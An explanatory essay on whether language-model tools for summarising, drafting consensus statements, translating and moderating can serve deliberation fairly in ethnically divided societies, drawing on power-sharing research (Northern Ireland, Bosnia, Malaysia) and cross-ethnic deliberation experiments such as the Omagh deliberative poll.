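# AI-Mediated Deliberation in Ethnically Divided Societies

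## What divided societies are and what AI deliberation tools do

AI-mediated deliberation uses language models to help people discuss a public question and find positions they can share. Deliberation means discussion in which people give reasons, hear others out and may revise their views before anybody decides. Researchers have mostly tried these tools in laboratories or on low-stakes questions (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025, *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*). Since 2020, though, the United Nations has run large online dialogues in countries such as Yemen, Iraq and Libya, and peacebuilders have begun to add language models to the method. In many of the places where agreement is scarcest, people vote, go to school and read the news along ethnic or religious lines. A tool that works for British participants discussing childcare may not work in those places.

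### Divided societies and permanent minorities

Choudhry (2009), in *Managing linguistic nationalism through constitutional design*, reserves the term "divided society" for a political community in which differences such as ethnicity, race, religion or language have become the basis for political mobilisation. In such societies, identity largely determines a person's party, school, media and neighbourhood, and groups distrust each other's intentions. Some scholars add the word "deeply". O'Flynn (2020), in *Deliberative Constitutional Referendums in Deeply Divided Societies*, uses it for divisions severe enough to threaten the state itself, and is most interested in cases where at least one major group has not yet consented to the political order, such as Cyprus and Northern Ireland.

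Losing a vote means something different in a divided society. Suppose a country votes on which language its schools will teach in, and 70 percent choose language A over language B. In one version of this country, people vote according to taste and trade. Exporters want A, some parents prefer B, and neighbours disagree. The 30 percent who lost are an issue minority. When the country votes on bus fares the next month, people split along different lines and many of the losers win. In the other version, everyone votes for the language they grew up speaking. The B speakers lose the school vote, then lose the votes on street signs, police recruitment and public holidays by the same 70 to 30. They are a permanent minority, repeatedly outvoted because of the group they belong to.

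*Minorities and Storable Votes* (2017) gives a numerical example of the same problem. A larger group A favours three proposals and a smaller group B opposes all three. Each member of A gains 3, 2 and 1 points respectively if the proposals pass, and each member of B gains 1, 2 and 3 points if they fail. Under simple majority rule all three pass, including the last one, which matters three times as much to a B member as to an A member. Even with a million proposals, A would win every time, and the results would be the same as if only A's members could vote. A common defence of majority rule is that winning coalitions are unstable, so losers can later join a winning one. That defence fails when coalitions are fixed by birthplace or mother tongue, because the losers can't switch sides.

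The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the term "persistent minority", separates this problem from the tyranny of the majority because the larger group may sincerely try to treat the smaller one well, but by its own idea of good treatment, which the smaller group doesn't share. For example, a majority of A speakers might pay for extra lessons in A for every child who speaks B. On the account the encyclopedia sets out, people have an interest in correcting one another's biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them. A group that never gets its way is denied both, so democratic decisions lose some of their authority over it. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) reaches a related conclusion by arguing that equal votes leave persistent minorities unequal in power, because numbers are themselves a form of power, and that real equality therefore sometimes needs formally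 unequal rules such as federalism. Political scientists class many such rules as power-sharing, meaning institutions that guarantee several groups a place in government, a veto, autonomy or a share of posts.

The language example resembles real disputes. Choudhry writes that in Sri Lanka, the choice of Sinhala for government services and public jobs fuelled Tamil demands that grew from language rights to federalism and finally to secession. Urdu's status as Pakistan's sole official language helped drive the secession of what became Bangladesh. In Turkey, Kurdish nationalists have consistently asked for schooling in Kurdish.

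Talking seems like a natural remedy because a group that can't outvote its rival might still persuade it, but O'Flynn lists several practical obstacles. The two sides may be unwilling to meet. If they do meet, each may hear the other's reasons as cover for group interests, and if they stay apart, discussion among like-minded people tends to deepen the split. O'Flynn quotes the political scientist Brendan O'Leary, who warns that people deliberate in "languages, dialects, accents, and ethnically toned voices". Analysts who share O'Leary's view would rather leave the bargaining to leaders strong enough to bring their followers with them. O'Flynn replies that leaders speak in such voices too, and that if they can negotiate inside well-designed institutions, perhaps ordinary people can deliberate inside them.

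### Three jobs for language models

A language model is a program that learns from a vast body of human writing (about 500 billion words for GPT-3, an early example) to predict the next word of a text. Its developers then train it further on people's judgements of its output, so that the output fits what users want (Sharoff, 2026, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*).

The simplest use of such a model in deliberation is summarising. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position* that citizens' assemblies, which bring together a sample of the public to work through an issue, typically seat 50 to 200 people. Larger exercises need trained staff to read, sort and condense what everyone said, whereas a language model can do that for thousands of contributions at the cost of the computing. Older software already does part of this work. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, an open-source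 platform, collects statements of under 140 characters and asks participants to click agree, disagree or pass on each other's. It then uses statistics to sort people into clusters by how they voted, so organisers can see which statements every cluster accepts. A language model becomes useful when organisers want those results as readable prose.

Writing a group statement is more ambitious than summarizing what people said, because the mediator proposes a text as common ground for the members to accept or reject. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts candidate statements from the written opinions of participants, who never speak to one another directly. It predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, returns the likely winner and revises it after criticism.

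Models also translate and moderate. Remesh, an online dialogue platform, lets up to 1,000 people answer open questions anonymously in their own languages and vote on one another's answers. The UN has adapted it in more than 20 settings, according to CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026). Translation is politically charged in divided societies, unlike in most consultations. Konya and colleagues worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders whose first languages included Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic. They considered full participation in one's own language necessary for the project's legitimacy, because language in that conflict has been an instrument of identity and a reminder of unequal power. Moderation covers civility checks, recommendations of what to read next, and safeguards that stop a few people from dominating. It is probably the most sensitive of these tasks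 between hostile groups, because the name of a city or an armed movement can be ordinary speech to one side and a provocation to the other, and a filter has to treat it as one or the other.

One system often does several of these things at once. CMI, a Finnish peace-mediation organisation, used WhatsApp chatbots to consult young members of Yemeni parties and movements, who replied by text or voice message in local dialects. The software transcribed the replies, translated them and sorted them into areas of consensus, contested claims and priority themes. A model has shaped the wording of output like this three or four times before an official reads it.

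### Two rival claims

People who look at such systems have two opposed expectations. The hopeful expect an AI mediator to give every group a fairer hearing than human chairs and notetakers do.

There is a decent case for AI mediation. Enríquez and colleagues observe that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, at the expense of shift workers and non-native speakers. Official language shuts out others. Sharoff describes a project on participation by migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities, in which between 92 and 96 percent of the sentences in sampled European Parliament and UN documents needed simplifying. A language model can simplify them on request. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the study behind the Habermas Machine, reports that participants (5,734 people) preferred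 the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. In a divided society, everyone in the room can usually tell where a human chair comes from by the chair's name or accent, whereas a program has no relatives on either side. Typing also hides participants' accents, though not their dialect or vocabulary.

The pessimistic expectation is that the same system turns the majority's framing into an apparent consensus. A majority framing describes a dispute as if the larger group's words, history or starting point were neutral. Choudhry found a clear pattern of this in South Asia. Politicians who controlled the central government tended to present a single official language as a civic project that would integrate everyone, and to dismiss minority demands for recognition as primordial ethnic nationalism, even though both positions favoured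 some group's mother tongue.

A language model could pick up such a habit without anyone intending it. Sharoff points out that models amplify the most frequent patterns in their data, and the larger group has usually written more of that data. Enríquez and colleagues, who broadly favour using AI in deliberation, accept that minority viewpoints are often scarce both in training text and in the summaries models write. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) lists amplifying dominant frames and flattening disagreement among the ways models may distort deliberation, but does not measure how often either happens.

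In the school vote example, the education ministry might ask, "How can we help pupils who struggle with the national language?" Speakers of A and of B send in thousands of answers, and the model writes, "Participants agree that schools should give more support to children who are still learning the national language." Very likely 90 percent of each group would approve. The model hasn't misquoted anyone, but B speakers wanted schools that teach in B, and that demand disappeared when the question called A "the national language". A high approval score can't reveal the loss, because B speakers do want their children to get help.

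The two expectations are less contradictory than they sound, because they rest on different ideas of whom a mediator should be fair to. If 80 of 100 participants come from the larger group and 20 from the smaller, a mediator that weighs every contribution equally is fair to all 100 as individuals, and probably fairer than a tired notetaker. But four-fifths of the text it produces will reflect the larger group's contributions. That is tolerable for people who are in the minority on one issue, since they will be in the majority on some other question, but a permanent minority gets a one-fifth share every time.

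### Four tests for the evidence

Whether either expectation holds in a divided society depends on four things: whether each group considers itself fairly represented, whether the agreement covers substantive issues, whether the process can withstand violence and sabotage, and whether it connects to people in power. Different kinds of evidence apply to each.

Fair representation is the easiest to measure. Auditors can compare a model's summary with the contributions that went into it, or ask contributors whether they recognise their own view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses the second method on a large scale. It collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions. A further 4,500 people, 450 per question, wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and whether they approved of it for policy. In a divided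 society, auditors need to report these ratings separately for each group, because an overall average can hide a minority's low ratings. If 80 people give a summary nine out of ten and the other 20 give it four, the average is still eight.

Getting ratings by group is difficult because the software may have no record of who belongs to which group. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that finds between two and five opinion groups from voting patterns alone. These groups may not match ethnic ones. To find out, organisers must ask participants for their ethnic identity, which people in a conflict have good reasons to withhold. Tests of the models are also relevant, particularly tests of how well they handle a minority's language and its version of a contested history.

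High agreement scores mislead most about substance, because a statement so general that all sides accept it and nothing follows from it can score better than any real compromise. A real compromise, as O'Flynn describes it, may require the majority to accept shared government and the minority to give up its claim to a state of its own. The essay *Deliberative democracy in divided societies* places the toughest issues in "mutually contradictory assertions of identity", which are very different from disagreements over a budget. Controlled experiments help test for substance when researchers publish the statements as well as the votes, so that readers can check whether either side conceded anything. Studies of people deliberating across ethnic lines without AI are just as useful, since they give some idea of how much agreement is possible.

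Online experiments provide very little evidence about violence because their participants don't expect militias to come after them. In the field, CMI warns, organisers face conflict parties who monitor participants and retaliate against activists, disinformation that spreads through the same channels as the dialogue, and spoilers, who join to wreck the process. Some protections conflict with others. For example, anonymity lets a woman in a war zone answer candidly, but CMI warns that without proper outreach it also lets spoilers in. Suspicion can do damage even without sabotage. Konya and colleagues, whose project ran from April to July 2024 during the war in Gaza, had to build a process that could withstand scrutiny from participants worried that the other side could tilt the results. The evidence for this test comes from field cases like theirs, research on how rumours set off riots, and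 the experience of peace mediators.

Diplomats sort peace talks into tracks by how officially governments take part. Track 1 is formal negotiation between governments, track 1.5 includes officials who take part unofficially, and track 2 involves no government. A track 2 dialogue may produce an admirable statement that binds nobody. Some digital dialogues have been much more closely connected to official decisions. In Taiwan, Small and colleagues report, Polis fed into government deliberation on the regulation of Uber and Airbnb, and in Libya the UN envoy Stephanie Williams ran dialogues on Remesh during ceasefire negotiations. Only case histories that follow a statement after its publication can establish whether anyone acted on it. Research on power-sharing is the place to look for rules that oblige a majority to act when it would rather not. Consultation without a link to decision-makers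 may do harm, since CMI finds that it can raise hopes the negotiations will not meet. Even a link to leaders does not guarantee that an agreement will be accepted. Voters rejected the finished texts of the UN-sponsored plan to reunify Cyprus in 2004 and the Colombian government's peace deal with the FARC guerrillas in 2016.

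## What power-sharing research says about protecting minorities

Political scientists have argued for about sixty years over how to stop a larger ethnic group from winning every vote. Consociationalists want the groups to govern jointly, each with a veto. Centripetalists want elections that politicians can't win without votes from outside their own group. Both have had to decide what counts as agreement between groups of unequal size, as must anyone who designs software to find common ground.

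### Guarantees or incentives

Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, examines eleven power-sharing settlements, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, and finds the same four elements in all of them. The government includes representatives of every important rival group (a "grand coalition"). Each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible. Seats and public posts go to the groups in proportion to their size. Each group has a veto, formal or informal, over the most vital matters.

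The four elements have different effects. In the country where A speakers outvote B speakers by 70 to 30, proportionality alone doesn't protect B speakers, because they are still outvoted with 30 percent of the seats. A grand coalition lets B ministers take part when the government drafts its school policy. Autonomy takes the decision away from the national majority, so that B speakers can run schools that teach in B. The veto covers matters the groups can't manage separately, such as the police.

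Lijphart's theory gives the least confidence that power-sharing will succeed in countries where a permanent minority faces a 70 percent majority. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, Lijphart (2002) names nine conditions that help it succeed. The two most important are that no single group forms a majority, a condition these countries don't meet, and that the groups are about equally well off.

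Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, argues that majorities want majority rule, so a majority accepts the guarantees minorities want only when it is temporarily weak, often after long violence. Once it recovers, it may abandon those guarantees, as Greek Cypriots did in 1963, three years after independence. Horowitz would rather keep majority rule and give moderates from several groups a reason to form the majority.

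The main example is Malaya in the 1950s. The leading Malay party faced a popular Malay rival and needed Chinese votes to beat him. Many constituencies were ethnically mixed, so Malay and Chinese parties could win seats by pooling their voters. To hold those voters together, each side had to compromise on its own group's claims. Nigeria tried a different device in 1978, requiring a winning presidential candidate to have support across two-thirds of the states. Indonesia and Kenya later adopted versions of this rule. *Cross-Ethnic Voting*, which grades such systems as strong, moderate or weak, finds that voting across ethnic lines is more common than critics of the approach believe.

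Incentives can weaken over time, though. Horowitz describes how Malay leaders gradually redrew constituencies and packed Chinese voters into a few large ones, where their votes elected fewer representatives. After ethnic riots in 1969, a new generation of leaders imposed a bargain much more favourable to Malays. By 2013, the Chinese and Indian parties in the ruling coalition held 11 seats, down from 40 in 2004.

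The two schools disagree about which theory Malaysia exemplifies, so its record is poor evidence for either. Lijphart's *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism* (1993) counts it as a consociational system that worked much better than those of Lebanon and Cyprus. Horowitz replies that it had no grand coalition, minority veto or proportionality. Wolff and Cordell's *Power Sharing* also classes it as consociational, but lists it among the cases that failed to produce long-term stability.

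Countries with ethnic conflict rarely adopt power-sharing. By Horowitz's count, 78 countries in the regions most prone to ethnic conflict had at least one serious incident between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them adopted any power-sharing device in central government, and nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years. Rwanda's 1993 agreement was never implemented, and genocide followed.

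### Counting consent in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland defines its minority veto as a numerical voting rule. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended three decades of violence between nationalists, who are mostly Catholic and want a united Ireland, and unionists, who are mostly Protestant and want to remain in the United Kingdom. It set up an Assembly at Stormont, in Belfast, where sensitive decisions require cross-community consent.

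Before any vote, each new member of the Northern Ireland Assembly signs a roll and may enter a designation of "Nationalist", "Unionist" or "Other". Under the Assembly's archived standing orders, a member who leaves the entry blank counts as an Other.

Some decisions, such as electing a Speaker or changing the ministerial code, always need cross-community consent. Members can also demand it on other matters through a "petition of concern". Under the current text of *Petitions of concern*, a petition needs 30 signatures, which can't all come from one party, and 30 members must confirm it after a waiting period. The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* rules out petitions on a few subjects, such as sanctions for misconduct. Members have used petitions freely. The Detail reported 115 uses from 2011 to 2016, before Parliament tightened the rules (*Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*).

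A measure that needs cross-community consent can pass in two ways, which FactCheckNI sets out:

- Under parallel consent, it needs a majority of all members voting, a majority of the nationalists and a majority of the unionists.
- Under a weighted majority, it needs 60 percent of all members voting, with at least 40 percent of the nationalists and 40 percent of the unionists.

After the 2022 election, the Assembly's 90 members comprised 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 Others. If everyone votes, a weighted majority requires 54 votes, including at least 15 from unionists. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), then boycotting the Assembly over post-Brexit trade rules, held 25 of the 37 unionist seats. That left 12 other unionists, three fewer than required, so the DUP could block the election of a Speaker even if all 65 other members supported the same candidate.

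In the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Eóin Tennyson, deputy leader of the cross-community Alliance Party, recalled that the DUP had blocked the election of a Speaker even though over 70 percent of members present had voted for it. Tennyson had signed in as "united community", which classed him as an Other, and said that his vote "effectively did not count". *Stormont's voting system is almost certainly unlawful* (Emerson, 2023) uses nearly the same words.

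This is a slight exaggeration, since Others do count towards the overall total. If all 35 nationalists and 15 unionists back a measure, they have 50 votes, and four Others can provide the remaining votes it needs to pass. But Others can't make up for a bloc's missing consent, and they can't stop a measure that both blocs firmly support. Twenty-three unionists, unlike 23 Others, can defeat a measure however the other 67 members vote.

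Tennyson's party would drop the designations and require about 60 percent of the whole Assembly. That would treat all members equally, but on the 2022 figures nationalists and Others together hold 53 seats, one short of the 54 needed. With the vote of a single unionist, they could pass a measure as "cross-community" even if the other 36 unionists opposed it. When the Assembly backed a reform motion in December 2025, every unionist who voted opposed it, according to agendaNi.

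The two kinds of fairness had conflicted in an earlier vote. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by simple majority to continue the post-Brexit trade rules, although all unionists voted no. In the Alliance Party's *Designation system at Stormont creates democratic deficit, says Armstrong*, a party member called it the first major vote to treat Others like everyone else.

Vetoes can also lead to what Horowitz calls immobilism, where each group can block the others on the questions the settlement left open. Matthew O'Toole, who leads Stormont's opposition and so has an interest in criticising the government, told the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee in June 2026 that the government was more than two months into the financial year without a budget. The parties had taken a year to agree a programme for government, and O'Toole called the sort of text they produce "a word salad of aspiration".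 It seems that politicians with vetoes can produce bland statements even without a language model. 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026) reports that in November O'Toole's party proposed relying less on designation in the long run while keeping protections for political identities.

### Who decides which groups exist

In Northern Ireland, politicians who are neither unionist nor nationalist can hold any seat they win, but Bosnia reserves some offices for members of three ethnic groups. Its constitution, part of the Dayton agreement that ended the war in 1995, names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as the "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others". The presidency has one member from each people, and the upper house, which can block legislation, has five delegates from each. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, therefore could not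 stand for either body.

In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the constitutional rules that reserve Bosnia's presidency and upper house of parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The court accepted that the rules had helped end a war marked by genocide and ethnic cleansing, but found them discriminatory and noted that groups can share power without completely excluding everyone else. It later ruled in favour of Azra Zornić, who would not declare any ethnic affiliation, and Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak living in the Serb entity, whose voters elect only the Serb member of the presidency. Fifteen years after the first judgment, Bosnia still had not changed the provisions. Horowitz's account of stalemate helps explain why, since minorities with guarantees may dislike the system but fear the alternatives more.

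John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, two leading defenders of power-sharing, distinguish between "corporate" and "liberal" forms. A corporate system writes ethnic or religious groups into law, as Bosnia does. A liberal system shares power among whichever parties the voters choose, ethnic or not. Northern Ireland mixes the two. Its community designations are corporate, but it allots most ministries by a liberal method, the d'Hondt formula, which takes no account of which community a party represents. The formula divides each party's seats by one plus the number of ministries it has already taken, and the party with the highest result picks next. If three parties have 27, 25 and 17 seats, the largest picks first and its figure drops to 13.5, so the other two each pick before it picks again.

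Lijphart at first treated ethnic divisions as more fixed than the evidence allowed, but he later came to prefer letting groups define themselves. In 1993 he recommended proportional elections and a right for any voluntary association to run its own state-funded schools. People who disagree about which groups matter, or whether the society is divided at all, can accept this arrangement because the votes settle those questions.

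Liberal power-sharing can also leave some minorities without representation, because proportional elections help groups that are large enough to win seats and organised enough to have a party. A small, scattered population such as Bosnia's Roma might gain the right to stand for office but never win a seat.

### What the statistics can and can't show

*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) tested whether keeping groups out of government leads to war. It used the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, for which country specialists identified 733 politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 states and coded each group's access to central power from 1946 to 2005. The codes range from monopoly, through senior and junior partner, to powerless and discriminated against. Groups excluded from power were more likely to start a conflict with the government, especially if they had recently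 lost power. Larger groups and groups with a history of conflict were also more likely to fight.

These codes describe who actually held power, whether or not any law required it. *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003) instead examines what negotiators wrote down, using 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. It records whether each settlement provided for sharing political, territorial, military or economic power, and finds that peace was more likely to last when a settlement covered more of these four kinds of power. The sample is small, and a clause in a peace agreement may never be carried out.

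In *Powersharing, Protection, and Peace*, Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) compared countries across the world from 1975 to 2010 and sorted power-sharing institutions into three types. Inclusive institutions guarantee groups a place in central government, dispersive ones divide power by territory, and constraining ones limit what any government may do, for example through independent courts and protected religious freedom. Only constraining institutions were associated with less civil conflict. This finding is uncomfortable for consociationalists, whose best-known proposals are mostly for inclusive institutions. In countries just out of civil war, however, inclusive institutions help democracy survive, while dispersive ones make it less stable.

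The results conflict less than they seem to. A minority minister has real access to power and would appear in the Ethnic Power Relations data, but a reserved seat may give a minority little power if the government can jail whoever holds it.

Selection can bias all such comparisons. Lijphart says that leaders made most decisions to share power amid great tension, and often violence. Countries with power-sharing could therefore look more violent than others even if power-sharing reduced violence. The bias can also make power-sharing look more effective than it is. If majorities concede guarantees only when they are exhausted, as Horowitz thinks, their exhaustion may keep the peace, rather than the guarantees. Hartzell and Hoddie's cases had all already reached a settlement, so they are weak evidence about places where the parties refused to talk.

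In *Who Inherits the State?*, Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016) partly separated the effect of exclusion from other causes of rebellion by comparing former French and British colonies. The two empires treated outlying groups differently, which changed those groups' chances of a share in government after independence for reasons that had little to do with later conflicts. When the researchers used only the differences in exclusion that came from colonial rule, exclusion still made rebellion more likely. There is therefore fairly good evidence that excluding a group from government is dangerous, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of including it.

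### Whether the groups should deliberate at all

Classic power-sharing leaves most of the talking to leaders. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (Lijphart, 2004) recommends little or no use of referendums. John Dryzek's *Deliberative democracy in divided societies* describes this approach as a painkiller that dulls the conflict by keeping citizens from arguing about it.

Dryzek wants a power-sharing state to make the sovereign decisions, and a separate public sphere, partly international, where opposing groups can disagree sharply. When a discussion will determine who controls the state, everyone in it has a reason to resist compromise and treat concessions as defeats. In a separate public sphere, people can discuss particular needs, such as safety or schooling, without first settling whose country it is. They can also change their minds slowly and in private, which is easier than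 backing down in front of an audience.

Distance between the groups may keep talk from changing political decisions. B speakers might persuade half the A-speaking public and still lose 70 to 30 in parliament, because A politicians have learned that they never need B votes.

In *Deliberative Democracy and Divided Societies* (2006), O'Flynn calls for deliberation inside power-sharing institutions and asks politicians to meet two standards. Reciprocity means offering reasons that members of the other group could accept, and publicity means offering them in public. Politicians who use a veto then have to explain it, and their opponents can answer. Over time, people may come to see themselves as citizens of one state as well as members of their own group. These standards are hard to meet for politicians who fear being called traitors. Horowitz observes that Northern Ireland's moderates periodically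 talk of joining forces but never do, because larger and less compromising parties flank them.

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, rejects consensus as a goal. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argues that every consensus rests on some balance of power and leaves somebody out, so presenting it as everyone's reasonable view hides who lost. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting for their side but accept the other side's right to do the same. Mouffe describes the danger of majority framing well, but she is less helpful on how people who were recently shooting at each other can become adversaries, who would still need to agree on some rules.

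### What each school would require of a tool

The earlier statement about extra help with "the national language" would probably win approval from 90 percent of A speakers and 90 percent of B speakers.

A consociationalist would first insist on those two separate figures, which max-min agreement also uses to score a statement by the group that likes it least. Participants would have to come from each group in fair proportion. An open invitation wouldn't ensure that because, as Lijphart warns, political participation rises with income and status. Each group could also declare a subject vital and stop the mediator from announcing a consensus on it. Yet neither safeguard would catch a bias in the question itself. In a power-sharing government, B ministers would help draft the policy, so the equivalent here is to require B speakers to accept the question before anyone answers it.

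McGarry and O'Leary's liberal version of power-sharing would let groups emerge from participants' answers, without making anybody register as an A or a B. *Sejdić and Finci* adds that people who fit no category must still count. But if the session also covers bus fares and hospitals, software that sorts people by their votes may split B speakers across several clusters. Agreement among all the clusters would then no longer show that B speakers agree, so organisers would still need to check the result against participants' ethnic identity.

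Horowitz's theory points to a different weakness, the lack of an incentive to compromise. He would not give hardliners a veto, and might accept a statement that moderates on both sides support. But Malay politicians compromised because Chinese votes won them seats. Bridging-based ranking promotes a conciliatory statement, but the participant who wrote it gains nothing and may have to explain it to angry relatives. To create an incentive, organisers would have to offer something that people or parties want, such as a guaranteed debate in parliament for proposals with support on both sides.

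The findings of Gates and colleagues support placing limits on whoever runs the deliberation. For example, an independent body with members from both groups could have the power to withdraw a misleading summary.

Dryzek would let the statement circulate in public debate without binding force, so that participants have less reason to posture. O'Flynn would instead publish it with each side's reasons and send it to an institution that has to reply. Mouffe would object to any text that recorded only the shared sentence. She would want it to also record that B speakers asked for schools that teach in B and that A speakers refused.

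## What happens when people deliberate across ethnic lines without AI

Lijphart would leave most of the talking to leaders, while O'Flynn thinks ordinary people can do much of it. Their disagreement is partly about facts, and a few researchers have brought people from opposing groups together and measured what happened. The results also provide a standard for judging AI mediators. If a day with human facilitators raises trust by ten or fifteen points, a language model that produces the same gain may save money but is no more effective.

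### Parents in Omagh

On 27 January 2007, a random sample of parents met in Omagh, a town in the west of Northern Ireland, to discuss the future of local schools. Catholic and Protestant children there mostly attended separate schools, and a falling birth rate was forcing those schools to consider cooperating or merging. Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland* calls the event the first deliberative poll in a deeply divided society. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, invite its members to an event and send them balanced briefing papers. Participants talk in small groups and question panels of experts, then answer the survey again.

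*Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) used the Omagh poll to examine whether distrust between the groups rules out useful discussion. Trust rose during the event. *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast, 2018) reports that the share of Catholics who thought Protestants were open to reason rose from 33 to 56 percent, and the share of Protestants who considered Catholics trustworthy rose from 47 to 62 percent. Favourable views changed much less, rising from 54 to 59 percent for Catholics and from 54 to 55 percent for Protestants.

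These before-and-after figures come from a small group. About 41 participants were Protestants, so a rise from 47 to 62 percent is about six people.

*How Can You Think That?* (2013) uses a control group to test a different outcome, whether participants learned the other side's arguments. It compares 124 participants with 150 parents who did not attend. Researchers asked everyone to list up to five reasons people might give for and against each of four proposals, including balanced enrolment of Catholics and Protestants. Participants listed over 35 percent more reasons than the control group. Protestants, who might have feared being outnumbered in mixed schools, learned at least as many arguments for mixing as Catholics did. When 93 participants answered again a month later, their lists were much shorter, though still somewhat longer than the control group's. They may have forgotten the arguments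 or been tired of questionnaires.

Parents' opinions on mixing pupils hardly changed. Support for sometimes teaching children from partner schools together went from 79 to 80 percent, and support for more integrated schools fell from 72 to 69 percent. Their opinions on practical questions changed more. The share who wanted to keep every existing type of school dropped from 60 to 43 percent, and support for partnerships with the closest schools rose from 60 to 72 percent.

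Most parents supported mixing from the start, and *How Can You Think That?* notes that Catholics and Protestants held similar positions on the school proposals. A Catholic who opposed mixed classes would hear roughly as many arguments for them from Catholics as from Protestants. Omagh is therefore good evidence that people can talk across an ethnic divide when the subject doesn't split them along ethnic lines. A vote on the language of schooling that set A speakers against B speakers would be a much harder test.

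### Talking about the border

In *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, Pow and Garry compare two mini-publics in Northern Ireland, one on an easy subject and one on the hardest. In autumn 2018, 75 people spent two weekends discussing social care for older people. In March 2019, 49 others spent a day comparing two forms of a united Ireland with staying in the United Kingdom. Pow and Garry expected the second discussion to go worse.

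More than 90 percent of participants in each forum said that they could express their views and that the discussion was respectful. They agreed with these statements more strongly in the constitutional forum. The difference came from people who were neither nationalist nor unionist, since nationalists and unionists rated the two forums about equally.

The evidence on changes of opinion is confusing, and asking participants whether they changed their minds is a poor way to measure them. In the social care forum, 63 percent said that deliberation had changed their views, whereas 55 percent in the constitutional forum said it had not. But when Pow and Garry compared people's preferences before and after, change seemed more frequent in the constitutional forum. The two surveys used different scales, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps people are reluctant to admit, even on a questionnaire, that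 they have changed their minds about the border.

Neither forum had the power to make decisions, and Pow and Garry acknowledge that higher stakes might have made the discussion worse. Dryzek would expect higher stakes to have that effect, since he wants to keep such conversations separate from decisions about who controls the state.

A more recent project tried to make the constitutional question easier by leaving it until late in the day. In *Translocal Deliberation*, Todd, McEvoy and Deane (2026) describe five "deliberative cafés" for more than 100 women from both sides of the Irish border. They chose women because they thought women were likely to share everyday problems even when they disagreed politically. In the four cafés that lasted a full day, participants spent the morning identifying shared problems and the early afternoon agreeing on what policy should achieve. They then discussed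 constitutions, using a worksheet with their own criteria down one side and various forms of a united Ireland or a reformed Union along the top.

The women still disagreed about which outcome they wanted, but they became interested in less familiar options that more people could accept, such as stronger cross-border institutions within the existing system, or a united Ireland in which some regions have more powers than others. The fifth café was a three-hour evening session that went more directly to the choice between Union and unity. Participants had too little time to discuss their problems, and the organisers struggled to get them to agree on shared criteria.

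This comparison suggests that the order of topics matters, but the evening café was also shorter and in a different place. The account comes from the researchers who designed and facilitated the cafés, and it gives no before-and-after measurements.

### Mixed groups and voting rules

Dutch and French speakers in Belgium have separate parties and media, although their conflict has not been violent. *Building bridges across political divides* (Caluwaerts and Deschouwer, 2013) reports an experiment from 2010, when the parties were deadlocked over reform of the state. Caluwaerts and Deschouwer brought 83 people together for half a day to discuss the country's future. They formed three Dutch-speaking groups, three French-speaking groups and three mixed groups with simultaneous translation. They also varied whether a proposal needed a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity.

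The researchers then coded 1,664 contributions for qualities such as justification, respectful listening and respect for counterarguments. Discussion was better in the mixed groups under every rule, although the researchers had expected people to argue worse with opponents than with their own side. Caluwaerts and Deschouwer (2015) write in *Bruggen bouwen over politieke breuklijnen* that the two demanding rules also produced better discussion than simple majority, because participants had to persuade more people.

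The study had nine combinations of language and rule but only nine groups, so presumably only one group tested each combination. One unusually thoughtful or bad-tempered group could therefore have affected the results a great deal, however many contributions the researchers coded.

The mixed groups also had no permanent minority. Belgium is about 60 percent Dutch-speaking, but the organisers split these groups equally between the two languages. In a group of five and five, even a simple majority needs a vote from the other side. In a group of seven and three, the larger side can reach a two-thirds majority by itself, and only a unanimity rule would force it to persuade anyone from the smaller side. Demanding rules seem to improve discussion, but how demanding a rule is depends on the size of the minority. Unanimity also has drawbacks, as Stormont's stalemates suggest, but the Belgian participants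 didn't face them because nothing happened if they failed to agree.

*Does Inter-group Deliberation Foster Inter-group Appreciation?*, by Caluwaerts and Reuchamps, examines whether the same 83 people came to feel differently about the other language group. Their average warmth toward that group rose from 6.61 to 7.56 on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose about 0.8 points more among members of mixed groups than among the others. The quality of discussion made no detectable difference, so meeting the other side may matter more than how well people argue with it. However, an effect of quality could easily go undetected with only 83 participants.

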